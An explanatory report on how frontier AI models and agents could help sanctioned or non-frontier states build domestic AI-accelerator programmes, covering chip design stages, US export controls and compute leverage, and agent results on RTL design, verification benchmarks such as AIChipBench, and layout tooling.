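# Frontier AI models as an aid to domestic chip programmes in sanctioned and non-frontier states

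## AI accelerators, chip design and compute as leverage

An AI accelerator is a chip for training or running AI models, such as Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs), Google's tensor processing units and Huawei's Ascend chips. A few firms in a few countries control the supply, and the United States in particular grants or withholds accelerators to influence other states. American companies also make many of the frontier models, the most capable AI models available at a given time, which customers usually reach through the provider's servers. Engineers can use these models to write and test circuit descriptions, program finished chips and sift factory data. A recipient, meaning a state with access to a frontier model or the firms inside that state, could therefore use the models to build up its own accelerator industry and depend less on chips that the supplier controls.

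China has the most to gain because it already has chip designers, factories and memory makers. Russia and Iran are under heavy sanctions and have much thinner industries. India and the Gulf states can buy American accelerators, though sales to the Gulf require a licence, so for them a domestic chip is an alternative to buying one.

### From architecture to working chip

Running a neural network mostly means multiplying large grids of numbers. An ordinary processor does a few of these multiplications at a time, while an accelerator has thousands of small arithmetic units working in parallel. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) traces the start of the deep learning era, around 2010 to 2012, to researchers who began training networks on graphics chips. Training a frontier model now takes many thousands of linked accelerators, and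 running it for customers (inference) can take even more. People in the field call this computing power "compute".

Chip design begins with the architecture, where architects decide how many arithmetic units the chip will have, how many bits each number will occupy, how much memory will sit close to the units and how one chip will pass data to the next. They trade off power, performance and area (PPA). Doubling the arithmetic units raises the peak speed, but it also produces more heat and enlarges the die, the rectangle of silicon that holds the circuit. The added units will sit idle if the memory cannot supply data fast enough.

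Engineers then write the design as register-transfer-level (RTL) code, which specifies what a circuit computes and stores on each cycle of the chip's clock. The RTL for a single arithmetic unit is short because the unit only multiplies two numbers, adds the product to a running total and stores the total on the next cycle. Much of the work is in designing the surrounding logic, which has to deliver the right numbers to thousands of these units at the right moment.

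Verification checks, before manufacture, that the design meets its specification. Engineers simulate the RTL on large sets of test inputs, compare the results with a reference model and use mathematical tools to prove selected properties. They are thorough because a logic error in finished silicon can force the firm to correct the design and pay for another manufacturing run.

The next step is layout, in which software converts the RTL into logic gates, places each gate on the die and routes the wires between them. Engineers use electronic design automation (EDA) software for this and for most of the checking. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, describes EDA as the bridge between design and manufacture. The layout must follow the factory's process design kit (PDK), a set of files with the rules and components for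 one process node. A design firm that changes factory therefore has to redo much of its layout. A process node is a generation of manufacturing technology, such as 7 nm or 3 nm. The number no longer matches any physical dimension, but a smaller number still means more advanced technology. When the layout passes its checks, the firm sends it to the factory, a step called tape-out.

The factory, or fab, builds the circuit on a wafer, a disc of silicon 300 mm across. It adds thin layers of material, prints a pattern on each with light (lithography) and etches away what the pattern leaves exposed. Older lithography machines use deep ultraviolet light (DUV), and the newest use extreme ultraviolet (EUV), which can print finer lines because its wavelength is shorter. A fab without EUV can split one fine pattern into several coarser exposures. SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, reached 7 nm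 this way, but the method adds steps and more chances for defects.

Yield is the share of manufactured chips that work. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* estimates that one wafer holds roughly 80 dies of Huawei's Ascend 910B. Raising the yield from 40 to 50 per cent would increase the number of working dies per wafer from 32 to 40, a quarter more from the same machines.

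To become an AI accelerator, a working processor die needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacked memory chips placed beside the processor. The speed at which a model runs depends heavily on how fast data can move through this memory. Advanced packaging joins the processor and memory on a shared base, and it can ruin parts that worked beforehand.

The last stage is software. Each operation in a model, such as a matrix multiplication, runs on the accelerator as a small program called a kernel, and a compiler translates the model's code into instructions for the chip. Nvidia's software platform is CUDA, and Huawei's counterpart is CANN. CSIS points out that a customer who leaves CUDA has to solve many hard software problems that CUDA already solves for free. A chip with poor kernels may reach only a fraction of the speed its arithmetic units allow.

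### Who controls the scarce steps

Making AI accelerators involves several countries, and some steps depend on a single company. The accelerator market shares below come from the American Action Forum, a US policy institute that draws on Stanford University's 2026 AI Index. The chip manufacturing figure comes from the Center for a New American Security's *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026).

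| Scarce input | Main suppliers | Country |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerator designs | Nvidia (67% of world AI compute in late 2025), Google (18%), Amazon (11%) | United States |
| EDA software | Synopsys, Cadence, Siemens EDA | United States; Siemens is German |
| EUV lithography machines | ASML, the only maker | Netherlands |
| Manufacture of the most advanced chips | TSMC (roughly 90%) | Taiwan |
| HBM | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | South Korea; Micron is American |

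More spending does not relieve these bottlenecks quickly. A new fab takes two to four years to build, according to CNAS, and sometimes longer. TSMC's 3 nm lines have run near or above their planned capacity since late 2025, and customers have booked its 2 nm lines through 2028. Memory supply is just as tight, partly because a gigabyte of HBM takes three to four times as much wafer capacity as a gigabyte of standard memory.

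Chip design (EDA) software is scarce because, CSIS argues, a developer must start almost from scratch, with its own layout algorithms, simulators, and models of factory processes that rest on decades of experience. By contrast, when Huawei lost Google's Android in 2019, it could build its replacement, HarmonyOS, on open-source foundations.

American leverage over chips depends partly on other countries. The only maker of EUV machines, the dominant manufacturer of advanced chips and two of the three HBM makers are all foreign companies. The MIT Center for International Studies concludes that Washington cannot slow China's progress substantially without the allies that make memory chips and manufacturing equipment. Most of the world's high-performance AI compute, however, is in the United States. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) puts the US share in 2025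 at around 75 per cent and the European Union's at less than 5 per cent.

### Compute leverage

Compute leverage is the bargaining power that comes from controlling who can get or use advanced chips. Sastry and colleagues explain why chips suit this purpose better than the other ingredients of AI. Chips are physical objects that a supplier can withhold, whereas anyone who has data, an algorithm or a trained model can copy it at almost no cost. Chip performance is also measurable, large clusters use enough electricity for outsiders to notice, and very few firms can make advanced chips.

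Let D be the compute a recipient can get without the supplier, S the compute the supplier offers, and V(x) the value to the recipient of having x units of compute. A recipient that refuses the offer forgoes V(D + S) − V(D), which is the most it should be willing to concede in return for accepting. Suppose every doubling of compute is worth the same amount and the supplier offers four units. A recipient with one unit of its own would go from one to five, or about 2.3 doublings. If its own industry raises that to two units, the same offer would take it from two to six, or about 1.6 doublings, and would be worth roughly a third less.

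A threat to withhold chips is also more credible when the supplier would lose little by carrying it out. CNAS argues that the current chip shortage gives the United States more leverage for this reason. When regulatory uncertainty stalled sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China in March 2026, Nvidia moved the factory capacity to its next generation of chips, which American firms had already ordered.

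For *The AI Export Dilemma*, Winter-Levy (2024) interviewed officials, companies and analysts and sorted American opinion into three camps. One would keep advanced AI within a small club of allies, another would sell it as widely as possible, and the third would trade it for concessions, country by country. The concessions discussed included security rules for data centres, distance from Huawei, votes at the United Nations and military basing. The Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA) likewise compares the power to allocate hundreds of thousands of frontier-class chips with basing rights and nuclear cooperation agreements. In a case close to such a trade, the Emirati company G42 reportedly divested from Chinese firms and removed its Huawei technology while its partner Microsoft was seeking US export licences.

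According to Winter-Levy, those who favour such trades want to make them soon, before growing Chinese output erodes the leverage. Some analysts think much of it has gone. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) calls the idea of US chips as a permanent chokepoint outdated, and cites reports of widespread smuggling and of grey markets in Malaysia and Singapore. In the small model, smuggled chips are part of D. If D is already large, help from frontier models has less leverage left to erode.

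The US Commerce Department has expanded its controls on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment unevenly since October 2022, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). It has also relaxed some controls. For example, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for some chips bound for China. A rule in force since 19 November 2026 extends licensing to data centres anywhere that provide large amounts of compute to Chinese-headquartered companies, adds licence requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, and rescinds most of the worldwide licensing scheme that the Biden administration issued in January 2025.

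### AI access as an inducement

Supplier states can offer the use of AI models as well as chips. *Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) makes the fullest case for doing so, in a proposal modelled loosely on the nuclear non-proliferation regime. Member states would regulate their own frontier AI, share its benefits and keep dangerous systems out of the hands of non-members. The shared benefits would compensate members for the burdens of regulation and restraint, particularly those that would gain little from AI by default. Possible benefits include cash, computing capacity for running models, help in building up domestic capacity, and subsidised access to frontier models. The arrangement depends on the power to cut non-members off from chips and data centres.

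*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, by Clare, Manning and Dennis, gives other motives for providing access to AI. Access can draw a state away from a rival supplier, make it dependent on the provider, or calm a race by making losing seem less harmful. The paper distinguishes between sharing the resources for AI development, access to finished systems, and profits, and describes sharing access as relatively tractable. States already join American-led groupings on AI supply for related reasons. Israel and Qatar joined one of them, Pax Silica, within 48 hours of each other in January 2026. *A Peace Etched in Silicon*, in Jerusalem Strategic Tribune, attributes this to the economics of AI.

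O'Keefe warns that a recipient might defect from an agreement and keep shared assets such as compute and model weights. The same risk applies to engineering work done with a model. Access looks safer to give than chips or weights because the provider keeps the model on its own servers and can close the account, but the provider cannot take back the verified RTL, kernels or factory recipes that the recipient has already produced. O'Keefe also concedes that a successful independent Chinese chip industry would seriously weaken the scheme unless China were a member. An inducement that helped to build such an industry would therefore weaken the power that makes the agreement enforceable.

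### The argument in four links

The case that model access erodes compute leverage rests on four claims, each of which needs the one before it:

1. Access to a frontier model saves skilled labour in the recipient's chip programme.
2. The saved labour yields better or earlier designs, software and manufacturing processes.
3. These yield more usable domestic compute.
4. More domestic compute weakens the supplier's hand.

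Any of them can fail while the rest hold. The first is most plausible for agents, which are language models run in a loop with tools. They can write RTL code, run the simulator, read the errors and try again. But engineers have to check the output, and any saving should be measured against what the recipient could manage without frontier access. Anyone with suitable hardware can run open-weight models, whose trained parameters are public, without a provider's permission. If these models do the job nearly as well, frontier access adds little.

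AI may also save labour on steps that don't determine when the chips are ready. A team that writes its RTL in half the time gets its chips no sooner if it then waits for the same factory slot.

The third link depends on what limits output. A better chip design does not supply the lithography machines or HBM a country lacks, but it may get more work out of each wafer. Better kernels can raise usable compute without more chips. Small improvements in yield have the most direct effect, because each additional good die could become an accelerator if there is memory for it.

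For the last link, the small model above assumed that extra compute becomes less valuable the more a state has. If the ten-millionth chip is worth as much as the first, the supplier's offer keeps its full value however much the recipient makes at home. CSIS leans this way, arguing that demand for intelligence, and hence for compute, almost certainly has no ceiling. In its analysis of China, CSIS also argues that the national total matters less than whether at least one Chinese laboratory can gather enough compute to match the American leaders. On that view, a given amount of domestic output removes a great deal of leverage if it brings a laboratory up to that threshold, and very little if it doesn't.

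### How this differs from using models for AI research

A more familiar worry is that a recipient will use frontier models directly for AI research. It might have them write training code and run experiments, or train its own model on their answers (distillation). This can produce a rival AI system, or an algorithm that needs less compute for the same result, within months. Developing chips with the models' help takes longer, but it produces hardware that the owner can use for any purpose, including training systems that no foreign provider would have agreed to help with.

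The two routes overlap in kernel writing but otherwise call for different safeguards. Even if a provider banned recipients from training competing models and enforced the ban perfectly, recipients could still use its models to debug an accelerator's memory controller or trace defects on a 7 nm line. The routes also require different evidence, because a model's score on machine-learning research tasks is a poor guide to its value to a team trying to raise yield.

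## Writing and verifying the logic of an accelerator

The strongest evidence that model access saves skilled labour comes from the RTL stage, where an agent can test its own work in a simulator. Agents have designed a complete processor and part of an AI accelerator this way, but they have also submitted many designs with faults that their own tests missed. Finding such faults takes more of a chip project's effort than writing the RTL.

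### From a 219-word brief to a processor

In *Design Conductor*, Krishna, Krishna and Chin (2026) of Verkor, a chip design startup, describe an agent that designed a small processor without human help. The agent uses frontier models and can run commands, edit files and start other agents for parts of the job. They gave it a 219-word brief for a core that runs RISC-V, an open instruction set. The core was to have a five-stage pipeline, average at most 1.5 clock cycles per instruction and aim for 1.6 GHz. The agent also had the RISC-V manuals and Spike, a RISC-V simulator that can serve as a reference model.

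The agent first wrote a proposal describing what each pipeline stage would do and how the stages would pass results to one another. It checked the proposal by tracing short programs through the pipeline cycle by cycle. For the multiplier, it traced seven cases, such as a multiplication next to a branch, and noted two major and three minor concerns. It then wrote the modules, each with a testbench, a program that feeds inputs to a simulated circuit and checks the outputs. Each module had to pass its testbench before the agent moved on.

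Modules that work alone can still fail together, so the agent next built a testbench for the whole core. It ran the same programs on the simulated core and on Spike and compared register contents and memory traffic. When the results differed, the agent examined the simulator's waveform files, which record how the circuit's signals change over time. It converted these files to tables and wrote short Python scripts to search them.

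One mismatch came from a jump. A pipelined processor fetches the next instruction before it has finished the current one. If the current instruction turns out to be a jump, the processor has fetched the wrong instructions and must flush them, which means marking them invalid so that they have no effect. In the test program, the instruction at address 0x2008 jumped to 0x2020, so the core should have skipped the instructions at 0x200c and 0x2010. According to Spike, the core should next have written 0x3224 to register x2, but it wrote 0x300c to register x5.

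The agent decoded the program and traced the bad value to the instruction at 0x200c, one of the two that the core should have skipped. It then followed the jump through the waveform. The signal for a taken jump switched on correctly, so the core had recognised the jump, but the unwanted instruction still reached the execution stage right behind the jump and later wrote its result. The fault therefore had to be in the flush logic, which should have cancelled that instruction when the signal switched on. The agent repaired the logic and reran the tests.

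This is routine debugging for a hardware engineer. The agent could do it alone because Spike gave the correct result for every instruction and the waveform showed what the circuit had done.

Once the test programs passed, the agent worked on speed. It ran the layout software, read the timing reports and revised the RTL. It took versions with a one-cycle and a two-cycle delay after a branch through layout and found that the shorter delay could work. After 12 hours it had several complete versions of the core, the best of which reached 1.48 GHz, 7.5 per cent short of the target. Krishna and colleagues compare its performance to that of an Intel Celeron from 2011. The layout uses ASAP7, a 7 nm design kit for academic research that does not correspond to any factory's process, so nobody could manufacture the core from this layout as it stands.

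The agent made some errors that a trained hardware engineer would be unlikely to make. It sometimes reasoned about RTL as if it were software that runs line by line, and it once concluded that removing dependent lines of code would shorten the slowest path through the chip. It eventually corrected such mistakes using timing reports, but this took extra computing. The agent also needed a precise specification, and without the limit on cycles per instruction, it sometimes produced a much slower processor.

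The method does not require Verkor's software. Hsu (2026) used Anthropic's standard coding tool, with a $200-a-month subscription and a single workstation, to turn a written specification into a 1.55 GHz layout in 2 hours and 34 minutes. An ordinary customer account is therefore enough for a recipient to produce a design of this size.

Some people in the industry objected that the models had probably seen open RISC-V designs in training. Krishna and colleagues call the objection specious, but they knew of no public precedent for their next design.

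### An attention circuit in 80 hours

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each new token, it uses stored data, called keys and values, about all the earlier ones in an operation known as attention. This store, the key-value cache, grows with the length of the text and takes up a great deal of memory. Google's TurboQuant algorithm compresses it.

Krishna, Krishna and Chin (2026) report in *Design Conductor 2.0* that a rebuilt version of their agent, using models released in April 2026, turned the TurboQuant algorithm into hardware in about 80 hours. They gave it Google's description of the algorithm, an existing software version and a brief of about a page. The agent chose the architecture and wrote the detailed specification itself, which the first version could not do well. The resulting circuit, VerTQ, sits between a processor and its memory.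 It shrinks the key-value cache by a factor of 4.3 and computes attention directly on the compressed data. Verkor intends it for cars, drones and robots, but a state short of HBM would have an obvious use for such circuits.

The version with eight parallel attention units contains 5,129 floating-point arithmetic units. The agent laid it out for a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose logic the user configures after manufacture, with a clock rate of 125 MHz according to design software. The team's brief left the connection to a physical FPGA for later, and Krishna and colleagues report no run on one. They estimate that the same circuit would occupy 5.7 square millimetres in TSMC's 16 nm process.

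The agent tested each module in simulation against a Python reference. It tested the whole system by feeding the simulated circuit data from Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model with 36 layers. Verkor had few simulation servers, so the only test that covered all 36 layers used a context of 64 tokens. The team says it could have simulated larger samples, such as 32,000 tokens, with more machines. The 64-token test would have missed any error that appears only when the cache is fuller. The brief told the agent to leave out all error handling, which a commercial chip would need.

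VerTQ was harder to check than the processor because there was no exact answer to compare its output with. The circuit uses 16-bit numbers where it can, so its results differ slightly from those of the Python reference even when it works properly. The agent had to trace each discrepancy to its source to tell whether it was harmless rounding or a fault. Most were harmless, but the agent found that the formula in the circuit that computes exponentials was too inaccurate for some inputs, and replaced it. VerTQ took 12 times as much model usage as the processor, and verification and timing took the most.

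For another design, the agent modified an open-source network switch so that it adds up numbers from several processors as they pass through, which speeds up the training of large models across many chips. The engineers specified this job in far more detail than the others, down to the format of each data packet.

*A3D* (Nallathambi, Knight and colleagues, 2026) uses agents to turn an ordinary C++ or CUDA program into accelerator logic. The agents find the functions that take the most time and rewrite them so that Catapult, a commercial tool from Siemens, can convert them to RTL. A recipient would need a licence for such a tool to copy the method.

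### Success rates on AIChipBench

Verkor tried the second agent on many designs and published four, so its results do not show how often the agent fails. Benchmarks can measure this if their tasks are realistic. Many early ones tested single small modules, which Zang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *The Dawn of Agentic EDA*, liken to judging an aircraft engineer by their paper planes.

Newer benchmarks are closer to engineering work. *ChipBench* (Yu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) contains 44 modules with a realistic hierarchy, 89 debugging cases and 132 tasks that involve writing a reference model to test designs against. Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic has since replaced, solved 30.74 per cent of the tasks in Verilog, a common language for RTL, and 13.33 per cent of the reference-model tasks in Python. In CVDP, a 2025 benchmark, agents use tools in a code repository and hidden tests grade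 the result. Build-A-Chip-Bench, from October 2026, requires agents to turn a description of a workload into a routed layout, which is scored on power, performance and area.

*AIChipBench* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) has the most relevant results for an accelerator programme, because it had agents build the circuits that run a language model. It recorded 9,136 attempts by four agents based on OpenAI's Sol 5.6 and Astra 6 and Anthropic's Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1.

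Each task specifies a small language model, from a four-layer miniature to versions of Qwen, Gemma and Llama with up to about 4 billion parameters. Wang and colleagues converted the arithmetic to whole numbers so every calculation has exactly one right answer. A reference program, called the oracle, gives the correct output and stored values after every step. The agent can query the oracle but cannot read its code. In some tasks, the agent adapts a working accelerator to a new model. In others, it receives only the interfaces between modules and some arithmetic components, and must write the rest.

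The agent has 5 to 30 hours, depending on the task, and limits on tool use and output. It can run a set of public tests while it works. After it submits, Wang and colleagues freeze the design and run hidden tests with new weights, new token sequences, resets after the circuit has been in use, and delayed memory responses. The design must also convert into FPGA logic, and failing any one test is enough to reject it.

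In a second track, the agent starts with a correct design and must make it at least 5 per cent faster while keeping it correct and adding at most 2 per cent more logic.

| Agent | Correct designs, share of attempts | Successful speed-ups, share of attempts | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 48.3% | 47.9% | 25.0 |
| Sol 5.6 | 61.2% | 39.3% | 24.5 |
| Astra 6 | 49.8% | 32.0% | 16.8 |
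| Opus 5.5 | 55.9% | 28.9% | 16.5 |

The overall score is the product of the two tracks' success rates, each averaged over its tasks. A score of 25 therefore means that roughly half the attempts succeeded in each track. The scores do not show the most the models can do, because all four ran at medium reasoning effort and about a quarter of the attempts at a correct design hit a time limit or another limit before the agent submitted anything. When Wang and colleagues raised every limit by half on one task, the number of accepted designs rose from 115 to 169 out of 288.

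Agents succeeded much more often when adapting an existing accelerator (48 to 79 per cent of attempts, depending on the task) than when building a full-size design from the interfaces (26 to 40 per cent). Each accepted full-size design required between 46 and 184 hours of agent time. A successful design may need little further human work. An engineer made the reference design for one task by changing 70 lines of an earlier model's working submission, which had nearly 30,000. These results favour a recipient such as China, whose firms already have accelerators to modify.

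The agents often broke correct designs while trying to speed them up, and 571 of 1,536 attempts ended without a correct design. When the agents succeeded, the typical gain in speed was 12 to 17 per cent.

### How a wrong stored value passes a test

Most of the difficulty in AIChipBench comes from the values that a circuit stores for later steps. Wang and colleagues illustrate this with a small decoder that they deliberately gave a fault.

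Modules on a chip pass data by a handshake. The sender switches on a "valid" signal when it has data, the receiver switches on a "ready" signal when it can accept it, and the transfer happens on a clock cycle when both signals are on. In the faulty decoder, the key-value cache saves an entry whenever "valid" is on, without waiting for "ready". This makes no difference as long as the receiver keeps up. At the second token of the test, the receiver was busy for two cycles, so the cache saved the same entry three times and held four entries instead of two.

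The second token was correct because the extra entries could do harm only when a later step read them. At the fifth token, the decoder's scores for the four possible outputs were 12, 12, −6 and −5 instead of 13, 12, −6 and −6, but it still picked the right token. The first wrong token was the sixth, so a test that compared only the first five would have passed the design.

A partial repair can make the fault even harder to detect. Wang and colleagues applied a patch that stopped the cache from saving duplicates but not from counting them. Every score and token in the public tests was then correct, but the entry count was still wrong. The full repair changes one line so that the cache saves and counts an entry only when both signals are on.

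An agent that sees only the outputs would get its first sign of the error at the fifth token, three steps after it occurred. To measure the effect of this, Wang and colleagues gave the agents the same tasks with three kinds of feedback. When a failed test reported only wrong outputs, 144 of 384 attempts produced an accepted design. When it also reported that some stored value was wrong, without saying which, the number rose to 208. When it identified the first wrong value and gave the correct one, 295 succeeded. This last kind of feedback did better than outputs alone for all four agents on all three tasks, by 25.0 to 46.9 percentage points. It also cut the agent time per accepted design from 13.4 to 6.5 hours.

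More information does not always help models debug. Wang and colleagues report that, in ChipBench, waveforms improved the debugging results of 8 models and worsened those of 13. That study gave models the raw signals and left them to find the fault, so the two experiments are not directly comparable. A design team can point an agent to the first wrong value only if it has a reference model that specifies every stored value. Established chip firms usually write detailed reference models anyway, but a newcomer would have to produce one, and Claude Opus 4.5's worst results in ChipBench were on this kind of task.

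Even the hidden tests missed many faults. Wang and colleagues retested 69 accepted designs on new token sequences, and 45 of them failed at least once within the 32 steps that the original tests had covered. The designs still gave exact results on 2,123 of the 2,208 sequences. Of the 85 failures, 9 occurred under normal conditions and the rest involved memory delays, a reset after use or a cache that was already partly full. The three reference designs, which engineers had written or reviewed, passed every sequence.

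### Why verification takes half the effort

A chip company whose design was right on 96 per cent of sequences would have to pay for another manufacturing run to correct the rest, whereas a software company could release its program and fix it later. Krishna and colleagues put the cost of a single tape-out at up to tens of millions of dollars. They put the cost of the masks alone, the stencils that carry a chip's pattern, at more than $30 million for a 2 nm chip.

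Estimates of verification's share of a chip project depend on whether they measure spending or time. Krishna and colleagues cite a common estimate that verification takes over 50 per cent of chip design spending. Verification Academy's *2026 Functional Verification Study*, which surveyed 604 engineers, found that it takes roughly half of project time, and Zang and colleagues put it at over 60 per cent of the design cycle.

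Much of the expense of verification comes from the number of possible cases. A circuit that adds two 32-bit numbers has 2⁶⁴ possible pairs of inputs, and trying them all at a billion tests a second would take 585 years. When Design Conductor 2.0 built such an adder, it ran 918,000 tests, chosen at random or to cover known trouble spots. An accelerator has vastly more possible cases because, unlike an adder, its behaviour depends on everything it has stored as well as its present inputs. Mathematical proof can cover every input at once, but only for the properties that someone thought to write down, and it becomes impractical for large circuits.

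Wang and colleagues checked their own tests by inserting 48 faults into correct designs. The public tests caught 3 of them. The full evaluation, which added hidden tests, conversion to FPGA logic and some formal checks, caught 43.

Simulation is also slow. A chip running at 1 GHz completes a trillion clock cycles in about 17 minutes, but that is far more than an ordinary software simulator can handle. In April Siemens (2026) announced that Nvidia had captured trillions of cycles of an unfinished design within days by running it on special verification hardware. A frontier model cannot replace such machines, which are sold largely by the same firms that sell EDA software.

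In an experiment at Berkeley, testing used far more computing than design. Cui, Hermida-Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *CHIA*, had Claude Opus 4.7 add three groups of instructions to an existing open-source processor, one much more complex than Verkor's. Model usage cost between $5 and $46 per group. The two larger jobs ran on a shared cluster of 28 machines, and comparing the design with a reference simulator took 50 to 66 per cent of all machine time. The researchers supplied the simulator and kept the test system where the model could not tamper with it. Two of the three extended designs then ran a standard benchmark suite of more than 25 trillion instructions without an error. This is the best evidence that agent-written logic can meet a high standard, but the result depended on people who knew how to design the tests.

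Commercial teams with all these tools still seldom get a chip right the first time. In Siemens' *The 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026), only 5 per cent of respondents working on custom chips reported first-silicon success, meaning that the first manufactured version was good enough for production. The figure was 14.4 per cent in 2024, and Semiconductor Engineering's *First-Time Silicon Success Plummets* puts the historical rate at about 30 per cent. The exact numbers deserve some caution because Siemens sells verification tools, only 320 of the respondents worked on custom chips, and the organisers changed how they recruited participants in 2024. Many respondents also work on processors and accelerators, which are among the hardest chips to verify, but this makes the survey more relevant to an accelerator programme.

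Errors in the logic remain a major cause of repeat manufacturing runs, but survey respondents also blamed firmware, power, clocking and security. Verification Academy's *Five Signals from the 2026 Functional Verification Study* describes how a product can fail even when every block is correct and every planned test passes, because some problems arise only when hardware and software interact under real working conditions. Better RTL from an agent would prevent only some of these failures.

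AI is already common in this work. Verification Academy's *AI in Functional Verification* reports that 82.8 per cent of participants had gone beyond pilot projects, mostly to find the causes of failures and to write tests, though only 9.0 per cent used AI throughout the process. The survey counted older machine-learning methods as AI, so its figures do not show how many teams use frontier models. First-silicon success fell over the same period, though chips also became more complex and AI may have limited the decline. The survey contains no evidence yet that AI has made first silicon more reliable.

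### The distance to a commercial accelerator

An Ascend 910B die covers several hundred square millimetres, judging by the estimate of roughly 80 dies per wafer. VerTQ would cover 5.7 square millimetres, in an older process with larger transistors. The AIChipBench designs are further from commercial products in performance. The reference circuit for the smallest Qwen model, with 0.8 billion parameters, produces about four tokens a second for a single user, whereas a data-centre accelerator serves models hundreds of times larger to many users at once.

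A commercial accelerator is larger than these designs and also needs controllers for HBM, fast links to other chips, power management, firmware and error recovery. The agents in AIChipBench worked within a module structure fixed by Wang and colleagues and did no layout. Krishna and colleagues say that their first agent also resolved faults in a much more complex processor and had no particular difficulty with millions of lines of code, but they give no success rates for such work. None of these projects has reported a manufactured chip.

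The experiments also relied on supporting work that already existed, with Spike, the integer oracle and the Python models giving the agents reliable answers to check against. Huawei and other established Chinese designers presumably have the equivalent for their own chips, as well as engineers who can judge an agent's work. A team in Russia or Iran building its first modern accelerator would have to develop much of this itself. Even at Verkor, human review is the main bottleneck in using Design Conductor 2.0, according to Krishna and colleagues. The only remedy they have found is for designers to think through the power, performance and area targets before the agent starts.

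## Physical layout and chip-design software

Once the RTL works, engineers use EDA software to turn it into shapes that a factory can print. A frontier model could help a recipient get better results from software it already has, or write replacements for software it cannot buy. Help with existing software has brought gains of a few per cent. Writing replacements could matter more, but the parts that are hardest to replace depend on measurements from a factory.

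### From logic gates to a finished layout

Layout begins with logic synthesis, which converts the RTL into a netlist, a list of logic gates and the connections between them. The gates come from a library of standard cells, small ready-made circuits designed for the factory's process. Many netlists can compute the same function, so the software looks for one that is small and fast.

In floorplanning, the engineer sets the outline of the die and positions the large blocks, called macros, most of which are memory arrays. The next step adds a metal grid to carry power, and then placement gives every standard cell a position. Clock tree synthesis builds the network that delivers the clock signal to all the storage elements at nearly the same moment. Finally, routing draws the wires on several layers of metal, following the factory's design rules, such as the minimum gap between two wires.

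A choice at one step can cause trouble at a later one. Packing cells tightly shortens the wires but may leave too little room for them, and the engineer may not discover this until routing, after hours of computing.

Signals also have to travel through the layout fast enough for the chip's clock speed. At 1 GHz, a signal has 1,000 picoseconds to leave one storage element, pass through gates and wires, and reach the next. The time left over is the slack. Engineers resize gates, move cells and rerun the software until no path has negative slack, which they call timing closure.

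They control all this with scripts, mostly in a simple language called Tcl. *OpenLayout* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a script that builds in a margin because transistors on the same chip vary slightly. Three commands make the timing software add 8.1 per cent to the delay of data signals and shift the clock by 4.8 per cent in the unfavourable direction. A path with a nominal delay of 900 picoseconds then counts as 973, and at 1 GHz its slack shrinks from 100 picoseconds to 27 before any allowance for the clock. The margin has to be large enough to keep chips from failing without wasting speed. A layout flow has thousands of settings like this.

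### Agents that run the layout software

Li and colleagues built a group of agents that write such scripts, run them in commercial software and read the results. The agents laid out ten open-source designs for TSMC's 28 nm process. One was a small RISC-V processor with about 15,000 cells and a clock period of 5 nanoseconds. Its timing slack fell from 1.362 nanoseconds before placement to −0.014 after placement, then to −0.127 after the clock tree was added. A round of optimisation raised it to 0.001. Routing then left one design-rule violation, which a final round removed. The whole job used 334,000 tokens.

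Nine of the ten designs met their timing target, but the final layouts of the three largest still broke design rules. The largest, a version of Nvidia's open-source accelerator NVDLA with about 1.5 million cells, had 85 violations left, and a factory would normally reject a layout in that state. The agents also did not check that the layout matched the netlist, which every chip needs before tape-out. In late 2025, Zang and colleagues knew of no industrial-grade chip that language-model agents had taken to tape-out without human help.

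Li and colleagues also tested models on single scripting tasks. On one of two commercial layout tools, Gemini 3.1 Pro got 18.9 per cent of the tasks right at the first attempt. Searchable manuals raised this to 60.0 per cent, and files drawn from senior engineers' experience, with sample scripts and fixes for common faults at each stage, raised it to 80.0 per cent. Li and colleagues attribute the low unaided score to the scarcity of EDA scripts on the public internet. Many of the errors were small, such as wrong syntax. The open-weight DeepSeek-V3 scored 77.8 per cent with the same files, so the engineers' knowledge made far more difference than the choice of model, though newer models may need less help. China has engineers who could write such files for its own tools and processes.

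The system keeps the netlist, the factory's libraries and the raw logs on the user's machines and sends the model only summary figures. This protects the factory's secrets and also leaves the model's provider with little idea of what the chip is.

Other agents search for better settings. *ORFS-agent* (Ghose, Kahng and colleagues, 2025) does this for OpenROAD, an open-source set of layout tools. In a typical round, the agent starts 25 layout runs with different settings, such as the target clock period and how full the die should be, and stops any still going after 30 minutes. It collects the results in a table, can call a statistical tool that predicts which untried settings look promising, and picks the next 25. The user states in plain language how much each measure should count. Compared with OpenROAD's standard autotuner, the agent improved wire length by up to 1.0 per cent, clock period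 by up to 1.3 per cent and a combined score by up to 2.7 per cent, with 40 per cent fewer iterations. The open-weight Kimi K2.5 came within 0.24 per cent of Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6.

*AgenticPD* (Ren, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reduces computing by saving the design after every stage. If the placement is good but the clock tree is poor, the agent can resume from the saved placement. With a budget of 20 runs per design, this improved performance by 2.4 per cent on average, area by 2.2 per cent and power by 1.1 per cent, compared with the same models without the saved stages. Timing got worse in two of the nine comparisons. The researchers, who work in Hong Kong and Nanjing, used only Chinese models.

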